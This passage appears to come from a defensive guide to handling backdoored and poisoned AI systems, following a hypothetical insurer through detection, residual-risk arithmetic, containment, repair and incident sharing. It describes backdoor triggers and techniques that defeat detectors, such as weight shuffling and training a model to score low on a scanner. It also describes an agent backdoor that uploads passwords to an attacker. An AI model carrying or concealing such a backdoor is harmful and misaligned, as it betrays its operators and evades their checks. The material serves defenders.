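*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that also suits rented models, because it needs only the model's answers and feeds each one back as the next prompt. Across six backdoored models, it set off a trigger 23 times, in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 10 times from repeating the same prompt. It found nothing in one of the six. Clean models produced 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds. Because the method set off triggers so rarely, a few dozen uneventful rounds would be very weak evidence that a model is clean.

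Software can also examine prompts as they arrive. *LoRAScan* (2026) looks for spikes of activity inside an adapter. In tests it rejected 98.5% of prompts containing a trigger and let through 96.6% of clean ones. If the insurer's claims assistant received 10,000 clean messages a day, it would mistakenly reject about 340 of them, so the method suits a system under suspicion better than routine use.

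### Comparing a model with a clean version

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original may show what it learned during fine-tuning. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of turning the differences into a ranked list of words. The best method takes the main directions in which the weights changed and works out which words the model's later layers would turn them into. In 11 of 12 settings, the top ten words included one that described the hidden behaviour. All the models came from one base model with 4 billion weights. Investigators who don't know the behaviour would still have to recognise the right word.

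Attackers can evade each kind of comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the backdoored model to look normal on ordinary text, which defeated methods that compare outputs or internal activity, and shuffled its hidden units, which defeated methods that compare weights. No single method withstood both attacks, so staff should use one of each kind.

A clean twin is often a better comparison for a suspect model than its base model. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger as highly in a control as in the backdoored model, because both had learned to recognise that phrase. The insurer can make a clean twin of the drafting tool by repeating the training with version 2 and the same settings. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that poisoned models moved further from their base than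 clean twins did. Comparing against a twin requires knowing how the developers trained the suspect, which the insurer knows for its own models but probably not for the call summariser.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for triggers by measuring how strongly each word in the vocabulary acts on the weights changed by fine-tuning, relative to several clean models fine-tuned from the same base. Without running the suspect models, the method named part of the trigger as its top candidate for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. But when the training recipes differed, it falsely flagged 2 of 6 clean models until Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size. An attacker who knows the method can also train a model to score low on it. The method missed both backdoors trained this way, although they still worked every time.

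If the original base isn't available, staff can train another clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues did this, then looked for prompts on which the two models still differed. Prompts containing the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones for a backdoor that responded to obsessive Harry Potter fans, but only 7 for a backdoor that needed two conditions at once. Related prompts often scored high too, so they could lead an investigator to a trigger that isn't in the test collection.

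A detector's good results in its developer's own experiments may not last. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes PEFTGuard, a detector for adapters that was nearly perfect on its own benchmark until other researchers found a weight-merging method that made it ineffective. Human investigators also struggle. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites an audit in which a team classified only one of five models correctly.

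### Tracing a bad output to its source

Once staff have a harmful answer, they can try to find the training examples behind it. Retraining the model without each example in turn would show whether the answer changes, but it would take far too long. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains the usual substitute, a formula that estimates how the answer would change if an example counted slightly more in training. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that these estimates tend to understate the effect of removing examples and can miss some poisoning attacks that the paper's corrected formula detects.

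Methods that compare how a model represents examples internally have done better, but their results vary. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) started from a prompt that triggered the backdoor and reports almost perfect identification of the poisoned examples, which made up 5% of a set of 5,000. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), a similar method found 49% of the poisoned examples on average, compared with 11% for random selection. Removing what it found and retraining reduced the attack's success rate from 81% to 57%, with large differences between runs. The remaining poisoned examples may have been enough to keep the backdoor working. Tracing is therefore more useful for identifying the bad dataset than for cleaning it.

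When a retrieval system gives a wrong answer, staff can trace it to a document without examining any weights. RAGForensics, from *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), retrieves the documents most relevant to the question and identifies those responsible for the wrong answer. It repeats these steps until the top results contain no poisoned documents, because removing one can move another up.

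The method in *Needle-in-RAG* (Huining Cui, 2026) narrows the search to a passage by hiding parts of the retrieved text, replaying the request and checking whether the answer changes. It had the best overall balance between accuracy and false positives in tests with two document collections, five kinds of attack and six language models. It works only if the log recorded which documents the system used for that answer.

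### What a negative test leaves

Even a good test leaves a considerable chance of a backdoor when the system was a strong suspect to begin with. Let *p* be the probability of a backdoor before the test (the prior), *d* the share of backdoors the test detects, and *f* its false-alarm rate. The probability of a backdoor after a negative result is:

*p* × (1 − *d*) / [*p* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)]

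Suppose a system has a 50% chance of having a backdoor before it is tested, and the test detects 80% of backdoors but wrongly flags 5% of clean systems. Of 1,000 such systems, 500 have a backdoor, and the test misses 100 of them. The other 500 are clean, and 475 of them pass. So 100 of the 575 systems that pass, or about 17%, have a backdoor. If all six of the insurer's exposed systems passed and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one had a backdoor would be 68%.

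The table shows the result for other priors and for a weaker test, with the same false-alarm rate.

| Prior | After passing a test that detects 80% | After passing a test that detects 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% |
| 20% | 5% | 14% |
| 50% | 17% | 39% |
| 90% | 65% | 85% |

The acceptable level of remaining risk depends on the system. In its response plan, the insurer set the shutdown threshold at 5% for the fraud screen and 80% for the drafting tool. At a remaining risk of 17%, the fraud screen would stay off but the drafting tool could run.

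A second test with the same accuracy would reduce 17% to about 4%, but only if the two tests miss different backdoors. Running the same scanner again adds almost nothing. Comparing weights and then comparing outputs is more useful, because different tricks defeat the two comparisons. Reese and colleagues likewise found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team.

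### Choosing a prior

A prior of 50% is defensible when staff know that a system used poisoned data but don't know how much it used or how later training affected the backdoor. Staff should not use 50% when they know nothing about the system, and they should replace it when the records support a better estimate.

According to the records, the phone assistant was trained on all 600 altered conversations. That is more than twice as many as Souly and colleagues needed, so a prior of 90% would be reasonable, though their backdoor was simple. For the call summariser, staff can multiply two estimates. If there is a 60% chance that the supplier used a poisoned version and a 90% chance that the backdoor then took hold, the prior is 54%. For the complaints sorter, 50% is a fair prior because the comparison of weights linked it to the drafting tool's base model. Without that link, a lower figure would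 be easier to defend.

Once the maintainers have confirmed that this dataset is poisoned, the lack of any confirmed case of a poisoned dataset spreading through public models doesn't justify a low prior. Nor does the system's good performance, another common reason, because a backdoored system would also work well.

The detection rate needs the same care, because published rates come from backdoors that researchers chose. The insurer can measure the rate on its own models by planting harmless backdoors in isolated copies, using about as many examples as the attacker did, and counting how many the scanner finds. If the scanner finds only half, a negative result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 50% to 34%. When the figures are uncertain, staff should repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible values. If the decision stays the same, they don't need a more exact figure.

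### Mistakes that leave systems off the list

Stopping at the first layer is the easiest mistake to make, and here it would leave out the complaints sorter.

Searching by name also misses affected systems, because a developer may have saved version 4 as "chat-data-final", or a supplier may have included it in a larger collection under another title. Searching storage for the hashes of the poisoned files finds exact copies but misses processed ones. Training software often converts text into tokens and saves the result, which has a different hash, so the map needs to link each converted file to its source.

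Caches can also reintroduce poisoned data. Suppose the maintainers publish a clean version 6 and the insurer retrains the claims assistant. If the training server finds an old copy in its cache under the same name, it may load version 4 again while the log records a request for version 6. Hashing the file the program actually loaded would reveal the mismatch. Staff also need to look for old copies in backups, container images and the laptops people use to try out models.

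The five systems with no path to service-chats on the map also need attention, because the map may have missed one. If a system had a 50% chance of depending on the dataset through a three-link path before anybody looked, and the map shows 73% of such paths, finding none would still leave a 21% chance. Staff should mark these systems "no known path" and check their training logs and storage records, starting with the systems that could do the most harm.

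## Containing the damage and restoring clean systems

The insurer can't test all six exposed systems in a day. It has to decide what each one may do in the meantime, and then how to repair those that have or might have a backdoor.

### Switch off, restrict or keep running

Responders can shut an exposed system down, limit what it can do, or leave it running while someone monitors it. If they shut down an unaffected system, the organization has to manage without it until staff clear it. Leaving an affected system running can do far more harm, some of it permanent. For example, an insurer may never recover money paid to a fraudster, and before anyone tests a poisoned model, its answers may enter another model's training data.

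The rule in the response plan, that switching off pays when *p* × *H* > *C*, leaves out the middle option. To include it, responders compare three expected daily costs and choose the lowest:

- Keep running: *p* × *H*
- Restrict: *R* + *p* × (1 − *b*) × *H*
- Switch off: *C*

As before, *p* is the chance that the system is affected, *H* is the daily harm if it is, and *C* is the daily cost of an outage. *R* is the daily cost of the restriction, and *b* is the share of the harm the restriction prevents.

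There is a 90% chance that the insurer's phone assistant has a backdoor. Suppose the backdoor could cost $50,000 a day, mostly through changes to customers' bank details, and that human staff could replace the assistant for $12,000 a day. Blocking the assistant from changing bank details would prevent 95% of the harm and cost $2,000 a day in extra calls. On average, keeping it running would cost $45,000 a day, switching it off $12,000, and restricting it $4,250. If the restriction prevented 70% of the harm instead, its cost would rise to $15,500 a day, and the insurer should switch the assistant off.

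A restriction has to work outside the model. Telling the model in its prompt to ignore suspicious requests may not affect a backdoor in the weights, but the bank-details database can block the assistant's account whatever the model does. CoSAI lists measures for different kinds of system, such as disabling an agent's tools or cutting off a suspect document source. For a plain language model, it suggests filters and a lower "temperature", the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Lowering the temperature would do little against a strong backdoor, because the attacker's answer is already the most likely one. A filter for "as agreed in Lisbon", the trigger phrase in the insurer's case, takes minutes to add, but a fragment of the phrase may get past it and still activate the backdoor.

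Leaving a system running under supervision makes sense only if the supervisor can stop the harm in time. Staff read every letter from the drafting tool before sending it. A 50% chance of a backdoor is below the tool's 80% shutdown threshold, so it can stay in use if reviewers know the phrase to look for and nobody trains a model on its letters. The fraud screen's threshold is 5%, so it is shut down.

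### What to copy first

CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containing an attack. That is too slow if the system may be sending money to a thief, since copying a large model and its documents can take hours. Cutting off network access or permissions doesn't alter the system's files, so responders can do that first and make the copies afterwards. They should not begin by restarting the system, deleting files or clearing an agent's memory. Two of CoSAI's containment measures, resetting memory and purging conversation history, destroy evidence unless staff have already copied it.

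The copying should start with whatever will disappear soonest:

1. The computer's working memory, if malicious code may have run, because a restart erases it
2. Agents' notes, caches and the document search index, which change as people use the system
3. Logs that are close to their deletion date
4. Model weights, adapters, prompts and settings
5. Every version of the suspect dataset

Staff record the hash of each copy kept as evidence and the name of everyone who handles it. They should also rename the copies, because a training program that finds datasets by name might load them. With a hosted model, staff can save only its answers and version number, and they should save these immediately in case the provider retires that version.

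### What each repair removes and leaves

| Repair | What it fixes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a malicious file or package | The code can't run from that copy again | Changes the code already made, and anything it stole | Rebuilding every machine that ran it |
| Change passwords and access keys | The thief can't use the old ones | Any other way in | Interruptions while staff update each service |
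| Rebuild a document index | Planted text no longer appears in searches | Copies in agents' notes, saved answers and logs | Processing the whole collection again |
| Drop an adapter | Any backdoor in the adapter | Any backdoor in the base model | Losing the adapter's skills until staff train a new one |
| Return to an earlier version | Anything that entered later | Anything that entered earlier, and old faults | Losing recent improvements |
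| Change the base model | Any backdoor in the old base | Poison in the fine-tuning data | New fine-tuning, prompts and tests |
| Fine-tune on clean data | Weakens many backdoors | Often a weaker backdoor, sometimes the whole one | A short training run |
| Unlearning | Weakens or removes some backdoors | Results vary with the attack and the method | A short training run, and possibly lower accuracy |
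| Retrain from a clean base | Removes the effects of all the poison that staff found | The effects of any poison they missed | The most training and testing |

When malicious code has run on a machine, responders should immediately cancel any keys it could have collected, even if they have already removed the code. Removing the altered LiteLLM release, for example, did not invalidate the passwords it had already collected. Responders should create new keys only on a machine that never ran the code, or the attacker may collect those too.

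A document index stores each passage as a list of numbers, called an embedding, that search software compares with the user's question. CoSAI recommends rebuilding the embeddings after removing poisoned data. Staff should build the new index from the cleaned collection, because an edited copy of the old index may keep passages whose source documents no longer exist.

Staff can detach an adapter only if it is still a separate file. Developers sometimes merge an adapter into the base model so the model runs faster. After a merge, staff have to fetch a clean copy of the base model and check its hash.

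### Fine-tuning on clean data

Fine-tuning appeals to developers because they already know how to do it and it often weakens a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three models that worked as programming agents. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the agent uploaded a file of passwords to the attacker. The researchers then fine-tuned the agents on 5,000 clean examples of programming work.

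| Model size | Attack success before | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The last column shows the rates after a second stage of training, in which the agents earned rewards for completing programming tasks. This stage made almost no difference to the rates in the table. When the researchers put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during this stage, but each rate comes from only 100 attempts, so the increase could be due to chance. Longer fine-tuning of the 7-billion-weight model on the same clean data did not remove its backdoor.

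A success rate of 8% is still dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 8% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once.

Whether clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor can depend as much on the training settings as on the data. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports nine runs of clean fine-tuning on one backdoored model, each with 25 passes through the data. The runs varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, and another setting that keeps the weights small. At the two lower learning rates, the backdoor still worked 99% to 100% of the time. At the highest rate, it worked 33%, 69% or 0% of the time, depending on the other setting. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions was 99% or 100% in all nine runs, so it could not be used to tell which runs had removed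 the backdoor.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as though certain examples had never been in its training data, without retraining it from the start. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on an image classifier and GPT-2, an early language model. The conditions were favourable, since each method received every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. No method consistently matched retraining without the poisoned examples.

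How well unlearning worked depended on the attack. One attack had reduced the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on the remaining clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to a retrained model's 89.2%, but this method usually failed against poison aimed at particular inputs. Gradient ascent, which changes the weights to make the model worse at reproducing the poisoned examples, left the classifier guessing at random in the same test. *MUBox* (2025), a later benchmark of unlearning methods, also found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

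Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoning changes a model's weights in a direction that training on clean data hardly affects. They found support for this in a simple linear model. It can't be true of every backdoor, since clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect in Zhan and colleagues' agents.

Newer methods do better in some cases. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) explain in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* that after gradient ascent, the trigger may produce a different wrong answer. This is because a classifier's probabilities add up to 100%, so reducing the probability of the attacker's label increases the others. Their method instead trains the model to give the same answer to two texts that differ only in the trigger.

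Chapagain and colleagues compared each repaired model with one retrained on clean data, using texts that contained the trigger. Their unlearning method came closest to the retrained model's accuracy in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. In one test on Llama 2, the gap was 0.4 percentage points, compared with 12.1 for the best of the other unlearning methods. The method did badly on a Mistral model whose trigger was an unusual sentence structure. After the repair, that model classified 47% of the triggered news articles correctly, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model.

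That method needs at least an estimate of the trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. In 115 experiments on agents built from one 8-billion-parameter model, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other experiments, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. Removing the second backdoor brought the original backdoor's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

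The researchers could still find traces of the original trigger in a repaired model's internal activity, and it is unclear whether later training could revive the backdoor. Models with several original backdoors were harder to repair. Planting another backdoor erased only about 36% of the original ones, although removing the new backdoor afterwards cleared 19 of 21.

Repair can also damage the model. *BackFlush* (2026), which also adds and removes extra backdoors, found that its gradient-ascent version removed existing backdoors but made the model less useful, while another version avoided that loss of usefulness. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a backdoor can lower scores on a test of general knowledge, possibly because the weights behind the backdoor also support ordinary skills.

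### When staff find only some of the poison

Researchers judge unlearning methods against retraining, but retraining fails if enough poison remains in the data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) altered 1% of the images in a training set, then retrained models without the altered images that a defender had identified. Identifying 80% of the altered images was not enough to remove the harm.

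One unlearning method in their tests, which weakens the weights most closely tied to the known poison, removed a simple backdoor when the defender had identified only 10% of the altered images. But it also reduced accuracy considerably and failed completely when the attacker had swapped the labels of two categories. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed a version that cut the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods still get rapidly worse when defenders identify less than 80% of the altered data.

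Retraining from a clean base, on data that staff can trace to a date before the attack, is therefore the better choice for a system that could do serious harm. Unlearning is more suitable for a model that nobody can retrain, or for reducing the risk during retraining.

### Repairing the insurer's systems in order

Repair has to start at the source and follow the dependency map. If the insurer retrained the complaints sorter first, the new training data would include letters from a drafting tool that might still have a backdoor. During containment, however, staff should immediately restrict the most dangerous systems, wherever they are in the chain.

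Staff block versions 3, 4 and 5 of the service-chats dataset by hash, including cached copies, and go back to version 2. This is safer than keeping version 5 and deleting the 600 conversations that contain the known phrase, because a second trigger might be hidden among the other 8,400 conversations that changed in version 3. Missing even a fifth of the 600 would also leave 120 in the data. That is fewer than the 250 that worked for Souly and colleagues, but this backdoor may not need as many.

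Staff should replace the four models trained on version 3 (the phone assistant, fraud screen, claims assistant and drafting tool) with new ones trained from the original base. Training the current models further on version 2 would be clean fine-tuning, which has uncertain results. If the insurer still has a phone assistant model from April, before version 3 came out, it can use that model in the meantime once staff have checked its hash and training record.

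Suppose the team can train two models at a time and each takes two days. It trains the phone assistant and the fraud screen first because they could cause the most harm, then the claims assistant and the drafting tool. Training the drafting tool before the phone assistant would bring the complaints sorter back a day earlier, but it would also keep the phone assistant restricted for two more days, at an expected cost of $8,500. The change is worthwhile only if a day without the sorter costs more than $8,500.

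Staff use the repaired drafting tool to write a new set of letters, then train a new complaints sorter on them from a clean base. They mark the old letters as unsafe on the map, along with conversations recorded while the affected models were running, so that nobody uses either for another model.

Only the supplier can retrain the call summariser. The insurer should ask for a new version along with the hash of its training data, because a supplier that says it has "fixed" the product may have only added a filter instead of retraining the model. The summariser can do little harm, so it can stay in use if staff check its summaries against the recordings.

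### What happens to copies of a withdrawn dataset

Publishing a clean version 6 of service-chats will not repair the copies people already have. The withdrawal of LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to images with captions, illustrates the problem, although it did not involve an attack. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material.

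LAION, the non-profit that publishes LAION-5B, withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and asked users to delete or clean their copies. It released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, so users had no official replacement for more than eight months. LAION (2024) said it had removed 2,236 links that matched child-protection organisations' lists, and tens of millions of others as a precaution. Many of the 2,236 links probably no longer worked.

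LAION had computed hashes of the original images in 2023 to protect the dataset against poisoning, so it could compare those hashes with the organisations' lists without opening any illegal images. People with old copies can compare them with the new version and delete any links missing from it. The missing links include millions of harmless ones, so the comparison doesn't reveal which are illegal.

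All of this depended on users acting voluntarily. LAION was still urging laboratories to stop using the old dataset when it released the new one, but it could not say how many copies remained. 404 Media's *Massive AI dataset back online after being cleaned of child sexual abuse* pointed out that people who had downloaded the original still had the links, and that models trained on it had learned from abusive material. Publishing a clean dataset fixes neither problem, so an organisation that hears of a recall has to search for its own copies and models, and it may have to work from an older version for months.

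### Deciding when a system may return

The evidence needed to return a model to service depends on how it was repaired. For a retrained model, the best evidence is the training record, with hashes showing that the program loaded a clean base model and clean data. A model repaired by fine-tuning or unlearning still derives from the poisoned one, so the evidence for it comes mainly from tests, which can miss a backdoor.

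Staff should repeat the comparison of requests with and without the known trigger, this time including fragments and different spellings of it. Any unexplained difference between the answers is a failure, even if the system no longer does what the attacker wanted, because the repair may have only changed what the trigger does. If 300 requests with the trigger produce no difference, the backdoor's true success rate on similar requests is probably below 1%, at a 95% confidence level. With 100 requests, the limit is 3%, and neither result rules out a second trigger.

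Staff also need to test ordinary performance, mainly to see whether the repair damaged the model. They can then update the probability that the system has a backdoor and compare it with the threshold in the response plan.

CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring and with criteria and approvals agreed in advance. The phone assistant might start with a tenth of calls and no access to bank details, then take all calls. Its permission to change bank details would be restored last, and a person would approve each change at first.

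After the return, staff should watch for several signs of trouble:

- Incoming messages that contain the trigger or parts of it, which may mean that the attacker is checking whether the backdoor still works
- Approvals or payments that differ from those of a clean model given the same cases
- Attempts to use cancelled keys
- Training programs that request a blocked file

The closer monitoring should last at least until each system's next routine retraining, when a forgotten copy of the poisoned data is most likely to be used again.

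### When a hosted model is compromised or disappears

A customer of a hosted model can change its own prompts, documents, tools and fine-tuning data, but if the fault is in the provider's model, the customer has to switch to another version or provider. It also has to switch if the model suddenly becomes unavailable for reasons unrelated to an attack.

Customers of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lost access to both models in June 2026. On 12 June, the US government used export controls to ban anyone who was not a US national from using them, including foreign employees of US companies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by suspending access for all users. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models had launched only three days earlier. The government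 partly relaxed the ban on 26 June and lifted it less than three weeks after imposing it.

Customers can mistake such a withdrawal for a technical fault. In *Tech Things*, theahura (2026) describes building a game when his agent reported that the model no longer existed. He suspected a problem with his login or usage limit, then began searching his own software for a fault, until a friend told him about the ban. Responders should check the provider's announcements before treating a missing model as an attack.

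Customers may get no more warning next time. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration had not published its framework for AI models, leaving it unclear which models it covers.

Falling back from Fable 5 to Mythos 5 would have failed because both became unavailable at once. A substitute from another provider avoids that problem, but other customers may turn to the same provider on the same day. The contract should therefore reserve enough capacity. No provider can switch off a downloaded model that runs on the organisation's own machines, but this option needs suitable hardware and the model may perform worse.

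The same prompt may produce different results with another model, so staff have to adapt and test prompts and tools before they need to switch. They should also keep their prompts and fine-tuning data outside the provider's service in case their account stops working. Each week, they can send a small share of routine work to the substitute model to check that it still works after changes to either system.

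## Warning other organisations and sharing what was learned

The insurer could trace its exposed systems because it heard that someone had altered the service-chats dataset, but other organisations that trained models on it may not know. An organisation's dependency map covers only its own systems and whatever its suppliers disclose, so people outside the organisation have to learn of a compromise from somebody else.

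### Why makers and users lose touch

The maker of a public component seldom knows who uses it. Hubs count downloads, but people can download most public models without logging in and then pass copies on. When LAION withdrew its dataset, it could only appeal publicly to whoever had a copy. On Hugging Face, a maker can "gate" a model, so users must log in and share their contact details before downloading it. The maker then has a list of direct users, but not of the people who use models derived from the gated model.

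Users often know just as little about a component's sources. The supplier of the insurer's call summariser named the service-chats dataset but not its version. If it had not named the dataset, the insurer would have had no reason to connect the maintainers' announcement with the summariser.

Separate organisations also find it hard to discover a common cause. The insurer traced its trouble to service-chats by comparing three misbehaving systems. If those systems had belonged to three different companies, none of them could have made that comparison alone. Somebody would have had to collect reports from all three listing each system's components.

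Warnings that pass from supplier to customer can get lost or delayed. If a warning has to go through four companies, and each has an independent 80% chance of passing it on, the last customer has a 41% chance of receiving it. If each company took three days, a warning that arrived would take 12 days. Makers should therefore publish warnings as well as sending them to their direct customers.

### What a warning should contain

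An organisation that receives a warning needs enough detail to search its dependency map and check any systems it finds there. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) recommends sharing information about the affected AI components, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. The centre, which is part of MITRE, based its records on STIX 2.1, a format for threat information that security software can read, so the recipient could use such a record to search its map automatically.

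After comparing the versions of service-chats, its maintainers might publish this notice:

| Item | Text of the notice |
|---|---|
| Component | service-chats, a public collection of customer-service conversations |
| Altered versions | 3, 4 and 5. The attached list gives the hash of every file. Version 2 matches our offline copy. |
| Dates | We released version 3 on 4 May 2026 and withdrew all three versions on 14 September 2026. |
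| Kind of compromise | Poisoned training data. About 600 conversations contain a phrase that may trigger a backdoor. We have found no malicious code. |
| Who is exposed | Anyone who trained a model on these versions, or on text written by such a model |
| How to check | Compare our list with the hashes of the files your training program loaded, including cached copies. If you used an altered version, ask us for the phrase and test prompts. |
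| What to do now | Stop training on versions 3 to 5, and restrict exposed systems that could do serious harm. |
| Still unknown | How the intruder got in, whether there is a second trigger, and whether anyone has used the backdoor |
| Next update | 17 September 2026 |

The notice leaves out the trigger phrase because anyone who knew it could use the backdoor. Exposed organisations need the phrase for testing, so the maintainers give it to them first. The maintainers can't keep it secret for long, since anyone with copies of versions 2 and 3 can find it by comparing them. After a few days, publishing the phrase probably helps defenders more than attackers.

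Other kinds of compromise call for different details. A notice about malicious code should list the passwords and keys the code could collect and the addresses it contacts. A notice about a stolen model should identify the version the thief took and any related models that might be vulnerable to attacks developed using it.

Makers should send the first notice before they know everything, then number and date each correction. Hugging Face, for example, had to correct its first account of how the July intruders got in. Makers should also sign the notice, because an attacker could send a false warning that tells users to "upgrade" to a malicious version. Recipients can restrict a dangerous system immediately, but they should confirm the warning through another channel before installing anything it recommends.

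### Hub notices and vulnerability databases

A model hub can stop new downloads faster than anyone else. Hugging Face disabled 13 fake repositories on the day JFrog found them. But disabling a repository doesn't remove existing copies, and a program that loads the model from its own cache may keep running without an error. Users may not revisit a model's page for months, so the hub should also contact the people it can identify and send the files' hashes to other hubs.

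Security teams already follow CVE, a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number and lists the affected products and versions. It works well for software packages, including some that attackers have altered. In 2024, for example, the backdoor in the compression tool xz received the number CVE-2024-3094.

Models and datasets fit the CVE catalogue less well than software does. An entry for the service-chats dataset could list the altered versions, but not every model trained on them. A scanner that compares installed packages with CVE entries would not find the dataset's influence in a model's weights. Installing a corrected version, the usual remedy, would not repair those models. A CVE number could still help by giving everyone the same name for the problem, if the entry included hashes and organisations searched their maps for them.

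The US government's newer clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, collects and checks reports of software flaws discovered with AI and helps to distribute fixes, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Organisations should still report active incidents through existing channels. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. Gold Eagle would help with a flaw in the software that loads a model, but it isn't designed to trace a poisoned dataset.

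### MITRE's incident sharing

MITRE also runs a programme for AI incidents, called AI Incident Sharing, which covers accidents as well as attacks. MITRE (2024) announced it in October 2024, after working with more than 15 companies. According to Dark Reading's *MITRE Launches AI Incident Sharing Initiative*, anyone can submit an incident online, and MITRE considers organisations that do so for membership. Members receive anonymised reports of incidents at other organisations.

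*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies and 45 new techniques and sub-techniques in the public ATLAS catalogue. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and has produced its first Rapid Response Report, a quick analysis of an emerging incident. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents organisations have submitted or the number of warnings members have received. Neither number can be worked out from the case studies, because ATLAS also includes researchers' demonstrations.

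Anonymity encourages companies to report, but it can remove details that others need. A company can use an account of how attackers poison conversation data to improve its defences, and the hashes of service-chats version 3 to check whether it is exposed today. CoSAI recommends sharing anonymised attack methods after an incident. If the incident involves a shared component, the report should leave out the victim's name but keep the component's name, versions and hashes.

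### CISA and the planned AI centre

The JCDC playbook describes how companies can voluntarily send CISA information about an attack on an AI system. CISA can check it, combine it with other reports and pass it on. The sender uses the Traffic Light Protocol to mark how widely the information may be shared. Red limits it to named recipients, amber allows sharing within a recipient's organisation and with its clients where necessary, green allows sharing within a wider community, and clear sets no limit. For example, a maintainer could mark the trigger phrase amber and the hashes clear.

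This process depends on CISA, which has fewer staff than before and was trying to hire more in February 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency had been missing from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force. Experts warned that without CISA the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. There are no public figures on how many warnings have reached companies through the playbook's process, so its value is hard to judge.

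In July 2025, the US AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Existing ISACs are membership bodies through which companies in one industry exchange warnings. The AI centre would be the first for a technology used in many industries, so it could connect a model's developer with an insurer and a hospital that use the model.

In February 2026, six months after it was proposed, the centre was still a plan and there were no warnings to evaluate. At a conference on 3 February, CISA's Nick Andersen said that a draft memo on setting it up was going through government, but that there was no timeline for creating it. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes him describing an "ongoing policy dialogue".

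Some companies doubt that a new centre is necessary. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the existing centres should do this work. It has an interest in that outcome, but its members already know one another and have ways to exchange confidential reports. However, a compromised dataset used in several industries could affect companies that belong to different centres, and a warning would have to reach them all.

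The name may already have caused confusion. *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), a press release carried by KTLA, announced a separate body that also calls itself the AI-ISAC. Organisations that join this body should not assume they have joined the government's planned centre. Until that centre opens, the insurer's best choice is probably to report to its industry's ISAC, the component's maker and the hub at the same time.

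### Legal duties in the European Union

Most reporting laws require companies to inform an authority, and some also require them to warn customers. The table gives the main EU deadlines as of December 2026.

| Law | Who must report | Deadlines | Whom else they must tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, on essential and important services | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health and cloud computing | Early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that notice | Customers whose service is likely to suffer, where appropriate |
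| DORA, on the financial sector | Banks, most insurers and other financial companies | First notice within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major and no later than 24 hours after learning of it, an update within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the update | Clients whose financial interests the incident affects |
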